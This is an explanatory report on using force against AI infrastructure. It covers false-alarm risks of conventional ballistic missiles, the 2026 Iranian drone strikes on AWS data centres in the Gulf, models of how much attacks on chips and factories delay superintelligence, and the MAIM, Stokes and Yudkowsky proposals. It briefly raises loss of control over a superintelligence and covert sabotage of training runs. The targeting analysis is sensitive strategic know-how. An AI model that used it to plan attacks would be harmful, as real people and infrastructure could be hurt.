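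The calmer interpretation fits the known facts better. The Cold War was over, there was no crisis with the West, and no evidence has emerged that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch. But a single harmless rocket, announced in advance, set off a nuclear alert. During a war, Russian leaders would have had the same few minutes to decide and more reason to believe they were under attack.

### What Russia says it would do

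Russia's current nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to attack Russia or its allies. This condition does not require the missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and it sets no minimum number. A separate condition covers aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons, but only if they come in a mass attack and cross Russia's border. Dark Eagle is launched by a rocket and then glides, so an adversary could not be sure which condition Russia would apply to it.

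In August 2020, two officers of the Russian General Staff wrote in the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that early-warning systems cannot identify which kind of warhead a ballistic missile carries, so Russia would treat any ballistic missile attacking its territory as nuclear. Putin had warned in 2006, while Congress was considering the Trident plan, that the launch of a conventionally armed ballistic missile could provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

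These statements are partly meant to deter, so they probably overstate how readily Russia would fire. On 19 November 2024, the day Russia published the doctrine, Ukraine fired American-made ATACMS ballistic missiles at a target in Russia's Bryansk region, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the ATACMS is a short-range missile that carries only conventional warheads, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russian leaders would have less reason to be confident that a missile from an American submarine was not nuclear.

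### Would a few missiles look like a first strike?

The National Research Council committee thought it extremely unlikely that another country would believe the United States was starting a nuclear war with "only a handful of missiles". An attacker trying to disarm Russia would need to hit hundreds of silos, bases and submarines almost at once. Russia could still retaliate after being hit by a few warheads, so its leaders would have good reason to find out what had hit them before responding.

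Recent wars offer some support for the committee's view. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried none, and no nuclear power is known to have mistaken it for a nuclear attack, though Russia had warned the United States about half an hour before. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at air bases in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but did not respond with them. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had about 30 seconds to judge whether one of the missiles was nuclear. Although Pakistan showed restraint, its military could not have found out anything definite in that time.

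The argument also fails to cover some of the things leaders fear, such as an attack that opens with a single missile, as was suspected in 1995. The committee acknowledged that the argument weakens further as the number of missiles grows. It thought a large salvo of conventional missiles could look like an attempt to disarm a country, and it called for a separate study before any deployment beyond a small force. Russian officials similarly say that if the United States had many precise conventional missiles, it could threaten Russia's nuclear forces without using a nuclear weapon.

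James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *Silver Bullet?* (2013) that the debate in Congress had focused too narrowly on the type of warhead. A country might also misjudge where a manoeuvring missile was heading. Even if it correctly identified the missile as conventional, it might wrongly conclude that the target was its nuclear forces. A preventive strike could lead to this last mistake, because a military laboratory or data centre may be near a nuclear command post or share its power and communications.

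The committee would presumably reply to Acton's concerns that eight missiles cannot disarm Russia, whatever they hit. That is reasonable for Russia, which has thousands of warheads, but less reassuring for a country that has a small arsenal or whose whole force depends on a few command posts.

If each launch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking a nuclear exchange that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths per launch, far more than a strike on most terrorist meetings could justify. If the strike prevented an expected 1.6 million deaths from a pandemic, as in the earlier example of a known laboratory, the chance of such an exchange would have to reach 1.6 per cent to cancel the benefit. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation suggests that the danger of a false alarm is a stronger reason to avoid routine use than to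 avoid a strike on a catastrophic threat that no slower weapon could stop.

### Ways of preventing a false alarm

The United States could tell Russia and China about a launch through a dedicated hotline. Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, told a Senate subcommittee that better communications would prevent misunderstandings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Need for Transparency*. Russia's warning about the Oreshnik is a good precedent. However, a 1988 agreement between Moscow and Washington requires at least 24 hours' notice of any strategic ballistic missile launch, and this weapon is meant for targets that may be gone within the hour. Russia or China might also pass the warning on to the target, as American officials feared Pakistan would in 1998.

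Notification works only if it reaches the right people in time and they believe it. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data, but it never opened.

Different flight paths would reduce the risk of a false alarm in some cases. A submarine can launch from a position where its missile does not head towards Russia, and a glider can steer around a country. The Air Force also planned to keep its long-range glider below about 150 km, far lower than a nuclear missile would fly. However, radar detects a missile on a lower path later, and a path that can change is harder to predict.

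The Air Force also suggested keeping conventional missiles at separate bases, such as Vandenberg in California, that had no nuclear warheads or equipment for handling them. Satellites could locate a launch from such a base, though observers would still have to believe that nobody had moved nuclear warheads there. Dark Eagle uses new launchers that have no nuclear role, but US Strategic Command, which also controls American nuclear forces, has the authority to use the weapon.

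Inspectors could check that a missile carries a conventional warhead, and the National Research Council committee suggested adding devices that monitor it continuously. The Congressional Research Service points out that periodic inspections cannot rule out a change of warhead since the last visit. The prospects for such checks have also worsened. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. These measures would not reassure a country that took no part in them.

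The remedies would probably work best in peacetime and against a target that no nuclear power cares about. They would work worst in a surprise strike on a site inside Russia or China, when there would be little trust and little time to explain.

### How much is an hour worth?

If a faster missile saves s hours and the threat doubles every D hours, the slower missile arrives to find a threat larger by a factor of

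2^(s/D)

Suppose the faster missile cuts the time from order to impact from ten hours to one, so s is nine.

| Doubling time | Extra growth during the nine hours |
|---|---|
| 4.1 days (SARS-CoV-2 in the simulations of its early spread) | 7 per cent |
| 3 days | 9 per cent |
| 1.6 days (RAND's silent outbreak) | 18 per cent |
| 1 day | 30 per cent |
| 6 hours | 2.8-fold |
| 1 hour | 512-fold |

For a threat that doubles every three days, using a fast missile instead of bombers prevents about 9 per cent growth. Cutting two days from the analysis would prevent 59 per cent growth. Spending on detection would probably help even more, since SARS-CoV-2 had been spreading for about 50 days before anyone had its genome. Preventing 9 per cent growth gives a government little reason to accept even a small additional risk of nuclear war when it could send bombers.

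A fast missile would help against a threat that doubles every hour only if leaders had already chosen the target and agreed to fire at the first sign of trouble. If they spent a day on analysis and debate, the threat would grow nearly 17 million-fold before they gave the order, and saving nine hours afterwards would hardly matter. Firing that quickly would leave them almost no time to discover that the warning was false, and the country under attack would have just as little time to interpret the launch.

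Speed matters most when the danger is about to leave a known place. If an insider reports that a group will move its only samples of a virus out of a laboratory in three hours, a missile that takes ten hours is useless and one that takes an hour may arrive in time. The fleeting shipments in the American studies pose much the same problem. The attacker would still need to know exactly where the samples were and have a warhead that destroyed them, since tungsten rods might only break the containers and scatter the contents. Both of the Defense Science Board's cases were set in neutral countries, where the local police, if willing and trustworthy, might reach the package before a missile could.

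## Attacks on data centres: the Gulf in 2026 and a model of wider strikes

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power and storage to companies and governments. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

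### Six months without recovery

According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS first said that unspecified "objects" had struck one of its buildings in mid-afternoon, Gulf time, and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. The next day it confirmed that drones were responsible. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reports that drones hit the two Emirati buildings directly and that the drone in Bahrain landed near the third. Water from the firefighting added to the damage.

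AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, which are up to 100 km apart and have their own power and cooling. If one zone fails, the others should take over. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they relied on a neighbouring zone, and that AWS leaves customers to arrange remote backups. Three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem all reported disruption. The disruption stayed within the region, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages worldwide.

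Drones disrupted AWS's Bahrain region a second time in late March, Reuters reported, though AWS's status page did not list the disruption as a new event, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Months later, cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site and Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia, accusing them of contributing to the attacks on Iran.

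In September more than 130 services were still down in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each country, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses in both countries. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

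The attacks show that large fixed sites are easy to find and that a few hits can disable them for months. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that data centres are hard to hide, and their guards and fences are there to stop intruders. AI data centres tend to be far larger than the buildings Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion.

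The data centres attacked in the Gulf were cloud sites, and a bank's software can run on spare servers in Europe. A company that lost tens of thousands of specialised chips might find no free cluster large enough to continue training an AI model. But a model it had already trained would survive, like a bank's records, if a copy were stored elsewhere.

### Is a data centre that serves an army a lawful target?

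The Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment. If the claim was true, it matters legally, because under the test that also applies to drug factories, a data centre that runs an army's logistics could be a lawful target even if the same servers hold a bank's accounts. The attacker would still have to weigh the harm to the bank's customers.

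The evidence for Iran's claim is weak. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities reserved for the United States, but that "contractor and non-operational data" may have been affected. Destroying such data would give Iran little military advantage. Iran's stated reason also concerned Bahrain, but the two buildings that took direct hits were in the Emirates.

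Cloud computing makes such claims hard to check from outside. Customers share machines, software moves work between buildings, and providers rarely disclose who uses which site. An attacker may know that an army is a customer but not whether a particular building handles any of its work. In that case, the presumption of civilian status would protect the building.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a military objective. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, military objectives include objects that help an enemy sustain its war effort, such as industries that fund it. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many lawyers outside the United States reject this definition as too broad. Iran's threat to American technology companies would be easier to defend under the Pentagon's definition than under a narrower one.

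A second dispute is over whether the law protects data itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports a majority view among its experts that data is not an "object" in the legal sense, so the rule protecting civilian objects does not cover it directly. The Red Cross has warned that this would leave essential civilian records poorly protected. A drone that burns down a data centre plainly damages an object, but the dispute affects how much weight the attacker must give to the records lost inside it.

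Preventive strikes face a further legal problem because Additional Protocol I requires the military advantage to exist "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A data centre training a commercial model is not yet contributing to military action, even if the model might give a rival a decisive lead next year. That may change as armies adopt AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that clusters which train and run military AI will become plausible targets, much as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. Attackers could then make a stronger legal case, but their strikes would often also disrupt civilian work on the same chips.

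### A model of attacks on compute

Iran's drones damaged three of the many buildings AWS operates. Stopping a country from building superintelligence would take a much larger attack, and *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long such an attack would delay it. The essay tests MAIM, the 2025 proposal for rivals to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

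The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of calculations a developer can perform multiplied by how efficiently its software uses them. If a new algorithm halves the calculations needed to train an AI model of a given ability, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

| Input | Source or value |
|---|---|
| Effective compute needed for a superhuman AI researcher and for superintelligence | AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress |
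| World growth in compute | Forecast by Romeo Dean |
| National shares and sizes of clusters | Mainly data from Epoch AI, a research organisation |
| China's share of world compute | About 14 per cent now, falling to 9 per cent by the date of the attack |
| Speed of software progress | An AI Futures Project model in which more compute produces better algorithms faster |

The fall in China's share assumes that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

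The model first calculates when a country would reach each milestone if nobody attacked. It then removes some of the country's compute and repeats the calculation. The delay is the difference between the two dates. The user can change the share of compute destroyed and choose whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether the attacks continue, and whether the government pools the surviving chips in one project.

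### Three levels of attack

| Level | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain only | The leading factories that make and package AI chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Existing compute and the factories | A similar peak, which falls off more slowly as superintelligence gets closer |
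| Maximal | The same, then 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delays |

The essay's overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. The delay was at most three years in every scenario where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

A simplified calculation shows why destroying data centres achieves so little. Suppose that a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and that an attack destroys nine-tenths of it but leaves the factories and building plans intact. If the stock was 1 on the day of the attack, then t years later it is

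2<sup>t</sup> − 0.9

| Years after the attack | Stock without an attack | Stock after the attack | How far the country is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 40 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 4 months |
| 3 | 8 | 7.1 | 2 months |

The stock of chips returns to its old level in about 11 months. Losing existing chips does not slow the supply of new ones, because factories make them, whereas new infections come only from surviving infections.

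Attacking the chip factories avoids this problem. The essay estimates that losing the few factories that make and package the most advanced chips would probably remove more than 90 per cent of new compute for years. Such attacks work best when most of the chips a country will need have yet to be made. Shortly before superintelligence, most of those chips would already be installed, and the attacker would have to bomb data centres instead.

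The best moment to attack comes before there is much evidence that an attack is necessary, which makes the decision politically difficult. According to the essay, before attacking the United States, China's leaders would have to be sure that it was close to superintelligence, expect it to use that power to overcome their nuclear deterrent, and regard the likely retaliation as bearable. They would be unlikely to believe all this several years in advance.

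### Pooling the chips that survive

The attacked government could also take over the surviving chips. In the model, it gives the leading company 90% of them and of all chips made later, and the company uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the company can end up with more compute for research than it would have had without the attack. The essay suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have this effect if it alarmed Washington enough.

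For example, suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's chips and uses 37 per cent of them to serve customers, the share the essay gives for a leading laboratory. That leaves about 16 per cent of the country's chips for its research. If bombs destroy half of the country's chips and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest, all for research, the company has 45 per cent of the original total for research, almost three times its previous share. The attacker would have to destroy more than 82 per cent of the country's chips to leave the company with fewer research chips than before.

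The model probably understates the difficulty of pooling chips. In the model, the government can transfer them in the same month as the attack. In practice, the chips would be spread over many sites and belong to companies with different software and contracts to honour, so officials would probably need months to agree on compensation and get the machines working together. Still, a government whose country had just been bombed would have unusual powers and a strong motive to use them.

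### Several dozen targets

The essay estimates that a serious attack would involve several dozen data centres and chip factories. Each might have several halls or grid connections that the attacker would have to hit separately. If most of the targets were on the mainland of a nuclear power, the attack would look very different from the "handful of missiles" that the National Research Council thought nobody would mistake for the start of a nuclear war. The model's delay estimates leave out retaliation, so even the results most favourable to the attacker assume that no nuclear war follows.

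An attack would be harder for China than for the United States, because China would have to destroy more compute and its forces are less able to strike far from home. It also relies on imported Nvidia chips, so wrecking the factories that supply the United States would damage China's own AI industry. The essay concludes that a Chinese attack would be almost infeasible.

The delay might also be a poor time for making AI safer. A country that had just lost its data centres would probably move its AI projects into hardened sites under military control and put more effort into weapons. Safety researchers would have to work in the middle of a conflict. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly forecasts that a war in which leaders come to see AI as decisive would bring attacks on factories and data centres, secret projects and little room for safety research.

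### Would the building continue?

The result for data centres depends on the defender continuing to build on schedule. The essay accepts in a footnote that private investors and insurers would hesitate to pay for billion-dollar buildings that might be bombed, and assumes that the government covers the shortfall.

Experience in the Gulf supports both halves of that footnote. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Infoblox, compared data centres there to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off". OpenAI has still not signed a lease for the large Emirati project it agreed to join in 2025, and officials have discussed building underground, which would cost more. But Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Companies going ahead with these projects are betting that the war will eventually end, according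 to Hindustan Times. They might be less willing to make that bet if they were asked to rebuild sites that an enemy was still bombing.

Governments might well pay for rebuilding. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Leaders who believed that would have a strong reason to pay. But they could not quickly replace chip factories or power connections, and they might have to defend the new sites. If rebuilding took three years instead of one, the attack would cause considerably more delay than in the model's standard case.

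### Would better algorithms make up the loss?

Better algorithms now make software perhaps ten times more efficient each year. At that pace, one year of improvements after an attack would make up for the loss of nine-tenths of a country's chips. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so losing them would also slow those improvements.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, another LessWrong post, estimates how much. It considers a company whose compute for research and training falls to a tenth and stays there. Research effort grows with compute raised to the power α, which is below 1 because doubling the chips less than doubles the useful research. The difficulty of further progress grows with software efficiency raised to the power β. Working through the post's equations, progress becomes slower by a factor of about

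N = 10<sup>(α + β)/(1 + β)</sup>

If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, β is large and N approaches 10. If improvements stay equally easy to find, β is zero and N is 10<sup>α</sup>. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, N is 5.6.

The post's modified version of the AI Futures Project's model gives a median slowdown of sixfold, with an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 8. The uncertainty comes mostly from the current rate of software progress. Another important input, how much research depends on compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

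*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an AI Futures Project estimate that the final stage, from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, would take 18 months at full speed. Combining that figure with the slowdown gives a rough estimate of the delay if compute stayed at a tenth throughout.

| Time left at full speed | Delay if 3.5 times slower | Delay if 6 times slower | Delay if 8 times slower |
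|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3.8 years | 7.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 12 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 3 months | 7.5 months | 15 months | 21 months |

These delays are longer than the strike model's. With a year to go, the middle estimate is five years, while the strike model's maximum is three. One reason is the table's assumption that the defender's compute stays at a tenth indefinitely, which an attacker could achieve only by bombing for years. Even in the strike model's maximal case, some new chips survive each month.

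Another reason may be how the models treat past training. The AI Futures Project's standard model multiplies all the computing ever spent on training by the efficiency of the latest software, as if new algorithms improved training runs that had already finished. This makes recovery from a sudden cut in compute look too quick. The second LessWrong post corrects the error by applying each improvement only to later training. If the strike model inherited the error, its estimated delays are somewhat too short.

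According to a comment under the post, apparently by the strike model's author, the modelled delay to superintelligence was about 7.5 years in both countries when the attack cut the leading laboratory's present and future compute by 90 per cent and also hit the supply chain. The delay fell to six months when the attack came just before the final model would have finished training. In both approaches, therefore, the delay shrinks sharply as the attack gets later, though its length differs between them.

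Neither gives a reason to think that bombing could stop AI for good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually make it possible to go beyond today's frontier without big data centres. Sabotage could then slow progress but not halt it. An attacker could also bomb the wrong building, since a rival that expected an attack would have a strong reason to hide its most advanced work.

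### What the model leaves out

The strike model covers chips and software progress, but not what a developer might save from a data centre before a strike. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines an AI Futures Project plan for the United States and China to pause software progress while they build more compute. It warns that a country breaking the agreement could copy its trained models and algorithms elsewhere just before the other side destroyed its data centres. That country would have a head start in rebuilding, so the attacker would also have to destroy its chip factories.

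Forethought also cites an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the final stretch about five times faster. Under the plan, compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so a final stretch that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. The United States launched its missile strike on al-Shifa 13 days after the embassy bombings of 1998. A government that took as long to strike in 2033 would hit its target less than two days before the final stretch ended.

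## Proposals to stop a rival's superintelligence by force

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known argument that governments would attack a rival's AI project and that fear of such an attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

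### Why a rival would sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, considers the race to superintelligence from the position of the state that is behind. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and China is not. If American developers keep control of the system, the United States may gain a power that no Chinese weapon can offset. If they lose control, the system may harm China along with everybody else. Either outcome endangers China, so it has a reason to interfere without first settling whether anyone could control a superintelligence, a question on which AI researchers disagree sharply.

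Supporters of these proposals most fear the point at which AI systems take over AI research. If those systems made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A state that waited for proof would have very little time left to act, so an attack would have to be preventive.

They expect a rival to begin with quiet measures and climb from there.

| Step | Example | What the victim would know |
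|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies learn how a project works and where its weak points are | Possibly nothing |
| Covert sabotage | An insider or hacker corrupts the training so that the model disappoints | It might blame its own engineers |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station | That someone attacked it, but perhaps not who |
| Physical attack | Missiles or bombs hit the data centre | Almost certainly who did it |
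| Wider hostilities | The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI | Everything except where it will end |

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, cites Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage. The computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. They consider AI projects fairly easy to sabotage and think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also claim that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

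The most covert measures can delay a project but are poor at deterring one. A threat deters only people who know about it, and a laboratory that blames its own engineers for a failed training run will try again. A government that wants to deter a rival must eventually reveal its involvement, which makes retaliation more likely.

### Three safeguards

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to state which projects they would attack and how they would respond, so that nobody provokes an attack by accident or mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They want new data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would check what a site was doing without revealing its commercial secrets.

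Together, these measures would have each state leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack. This would be an unusual defence policy, but it has a precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

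### What Stokes recommended

The idea of bombing data centres made headlines in September 2026 because of *Superpowers and AGI*, a study published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match people on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

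The study ends with nine recommendations, none of which is a military strike. Stokes wants Washington to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, keep American technology from helping Chinese developers, and open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. He also wants a better way to track what goes into AGI and how capable the leading systems are. Other recommendations concern the digital infrastructure of authoritarian states, alternatives for countries that do not want to depend on it, and programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society.

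Two more aggressive recommendations are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. The study discusses forms of intervention including sabotage, cyberattack and, as the last and most dangerous, missiles and bombs.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented that list as advice, saying that the United States "should" try to sabotage China's systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted the same passage as something that a "laggard state" could do to "the leading state". The United States was several months ahead at the time, so China was the laggard with a motive for sabotage.

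Stokes declines to judge whether or when AGI will arrive and asks what would follow if it did, though both articles also say he considers it inevitable. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. Each of these points weakens the case for an attack.

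The newspaper story did have a basis, since Stokes raised the possibility of a strike before China had AGI if a surprise breakthrough put it close. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. An exercise may well persuade officials that the idea is hopeless, but it also produces target lists and trains people to use them.

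### The reaction in China

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior official on Asia, had co-founded CNAS, and warned that extreme ideas could pass from the think tank into policy. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. Its only comment on retaliation was that China and the United States are nuclear powers and that the meaning of such a strike "needs no elaboration".

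The commentary attributes the idea of a "preemptive strike" to the study. That is the wrong term for an attack on an unfinished project, and it makes the proposal sound more legally defensible than it is. The commentary also treats Stokes's remark that officials should work backwards from the science to the policy as an admission that influence was the aim all along. Stokes was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, whose physics an earlier generation of officials had to learn.

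A Chinese-language commentary carried by a Canadian news site was more careful, acknowledging that a think tank's study is not a US government decision. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who thought it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China might one day use them. China's foreign ministry does not appear to have responded. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, so the Chinese government had some reason not to draw more attention to the study.

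### Yudkowsky's ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, also thinks governments should be willing to bomb data centres, but for a different reason. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he argued that if anyone builds a superhumanly capable AI with present methods, everyone on Earth will probably die. He thinks no country can win such a race, so he wants all of them to stop. He proposes an international agreement that would close the large computing clusters, cap the compute anyone could use for training, and track chip sales, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he thinks the members should be ready to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

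The press treated Yudkowsky's proposal much as it later treated Stokes. Vice, for example, ran *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky replied that he had not called for nuclear strikes on data centres. He meant that the members should enforce the ban with conventional weapons, even against a state that could respond with nuclear ones. That is a real distinction, but Vice's objection still holds, because an American air raid on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese raid on one in Texas, would start a war.

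| | MAIM | Stokes | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | A rival dominates the world or loses control of its AI | China reaches AGI first | Anyone at all builds superintelligence |
| What would trigger force | A bid for dominance | Unsettled, so officials should study it | A large computing cluster that breaks the ban |
| Who would use it | Any threatened power | The United States | Members of the agreement |
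| What stays legal | AI work short of a bid for dominance | American AI work | Only AI work below a strict limit |

Yudkowsky's rule improves on the others by binding the states that enforce it. A state that had closed its own clusters could not easily use the ban as a cover for getting ahead. But a treaty does not bind a country that never joined it. The members would need the Security Council to authorise force against such a country, and the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, can both veto that. His plan therefore depends on those two governments agreeing first. Once they had, most other countries would have trouble getting enough chips to break the ban, and air raids would seldom be necessary.

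### Could a rival see how close a project is?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks MAIM into separate claims and weighs them, including whether China would notice an American project in time and whether nuclear deterrence would hold. For MAIM to stop a project, the rival must notice it in time, conclude that it has gone too far and dare to attack, and the attack must then work or make the other side give up. If each of those four steps had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about 24 per cent of the time. That risk of being stopped might frighten an ordinary investor, but a government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power for good would probably accept it.

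A large data centre is easy to see because it uses as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph its construction. But nothing visible from above shows whether its chips are training a new model, serving customers or running experiments. The algorithms matter as much as the chips, and they leave no trace outside the company. A developer can also keep its best model to itself for months. Stokes himself warns that AGI might arrive gradually, with no observable moment of arrival.

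A defender of MAIM can reply that many laboratory staff change employers or talk too much, and that spies have penetrated better-guarded places. This is a fair point about the general state of a project, but the project's own staff may not know whether the decisive stage will come in six months or three years, so a spy who reported everything accurately could still leave a president unsure of the timing. The uncertainty is most awkward years before that stage, when an attack on compute would cause the longest delay.

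### Where would the line be?

MAIM would require governments to react to a stage in a research programme, which is harder to recognise than the unmistakable event on which nuclear deterrence depends. Governments could set several kinds of threshold for acting.

| Possible line | What outsiders could check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips in one place | Power supply, buildings and chip sales | It does not measure how well the software uses them |
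| The size of a training run | Little without inspectors | Developers can split the work or improve a model after training |
| A score on a test of ability | Only what the developer allows | A developer can hide a model's full ability |
| AI systems doing AI research | Very little | Companies hand over this work a bit at a time |

Automated research comes closest to what Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. Companies have been handing parts of research to AI systems for years, and a human team doesn't become an automated one on any particular day, so a developer that moves in small steps never gives its rival an obvious moment to act. The strategist Thomas Schelling described how a child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with its feet in, then stand up, then wade a little, until the parent wonders what happened to the rule.

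The chip count is the easiest threshold to check, and the one Yudkowsky prefers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That limit is clear enough to enforce, but only because it applies to almost everyone. This can work for a ban, but two powers that intend to keep competing need a threshold that permits most of what they are doing.

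Governments sometimes deter with vague threats. The United States, for example, has never said exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan. But only the response is vague in that case, because everyone would recognise an invasion. If a threat against AI development is also vague about what would trigger it, careful developers won't know when to stop and reckless ones can always claim not to have reached that point.

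### Would a nuclear power back down?

A government that receives an ultimatum may suspect that more will follow. If the United States closed an AI project because China threatened to bomb it, China could make another threat over something else, and other governments would learn that such threats work. An American president would also have to explain to voters why a foreign government was deciding what American companies could build. Refusing the demand would be popular, and would probably be the president's first response.

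The most useful precedent is the Cuban missile crisis, in which a nuclear power gave way under threat of attack. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its nuclear missiles from Cuba, but it got concessions in return. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet missiles were also far from Soviet territory, whereas the data centres that matter most are in the United States and China and earn money there. Kennedy had considered bombing the missile sites, but the general who would have run the attack told him that it could not be sure of destroying every missile. An attacker would have much the same difficulty destroying every copy of an AI model.

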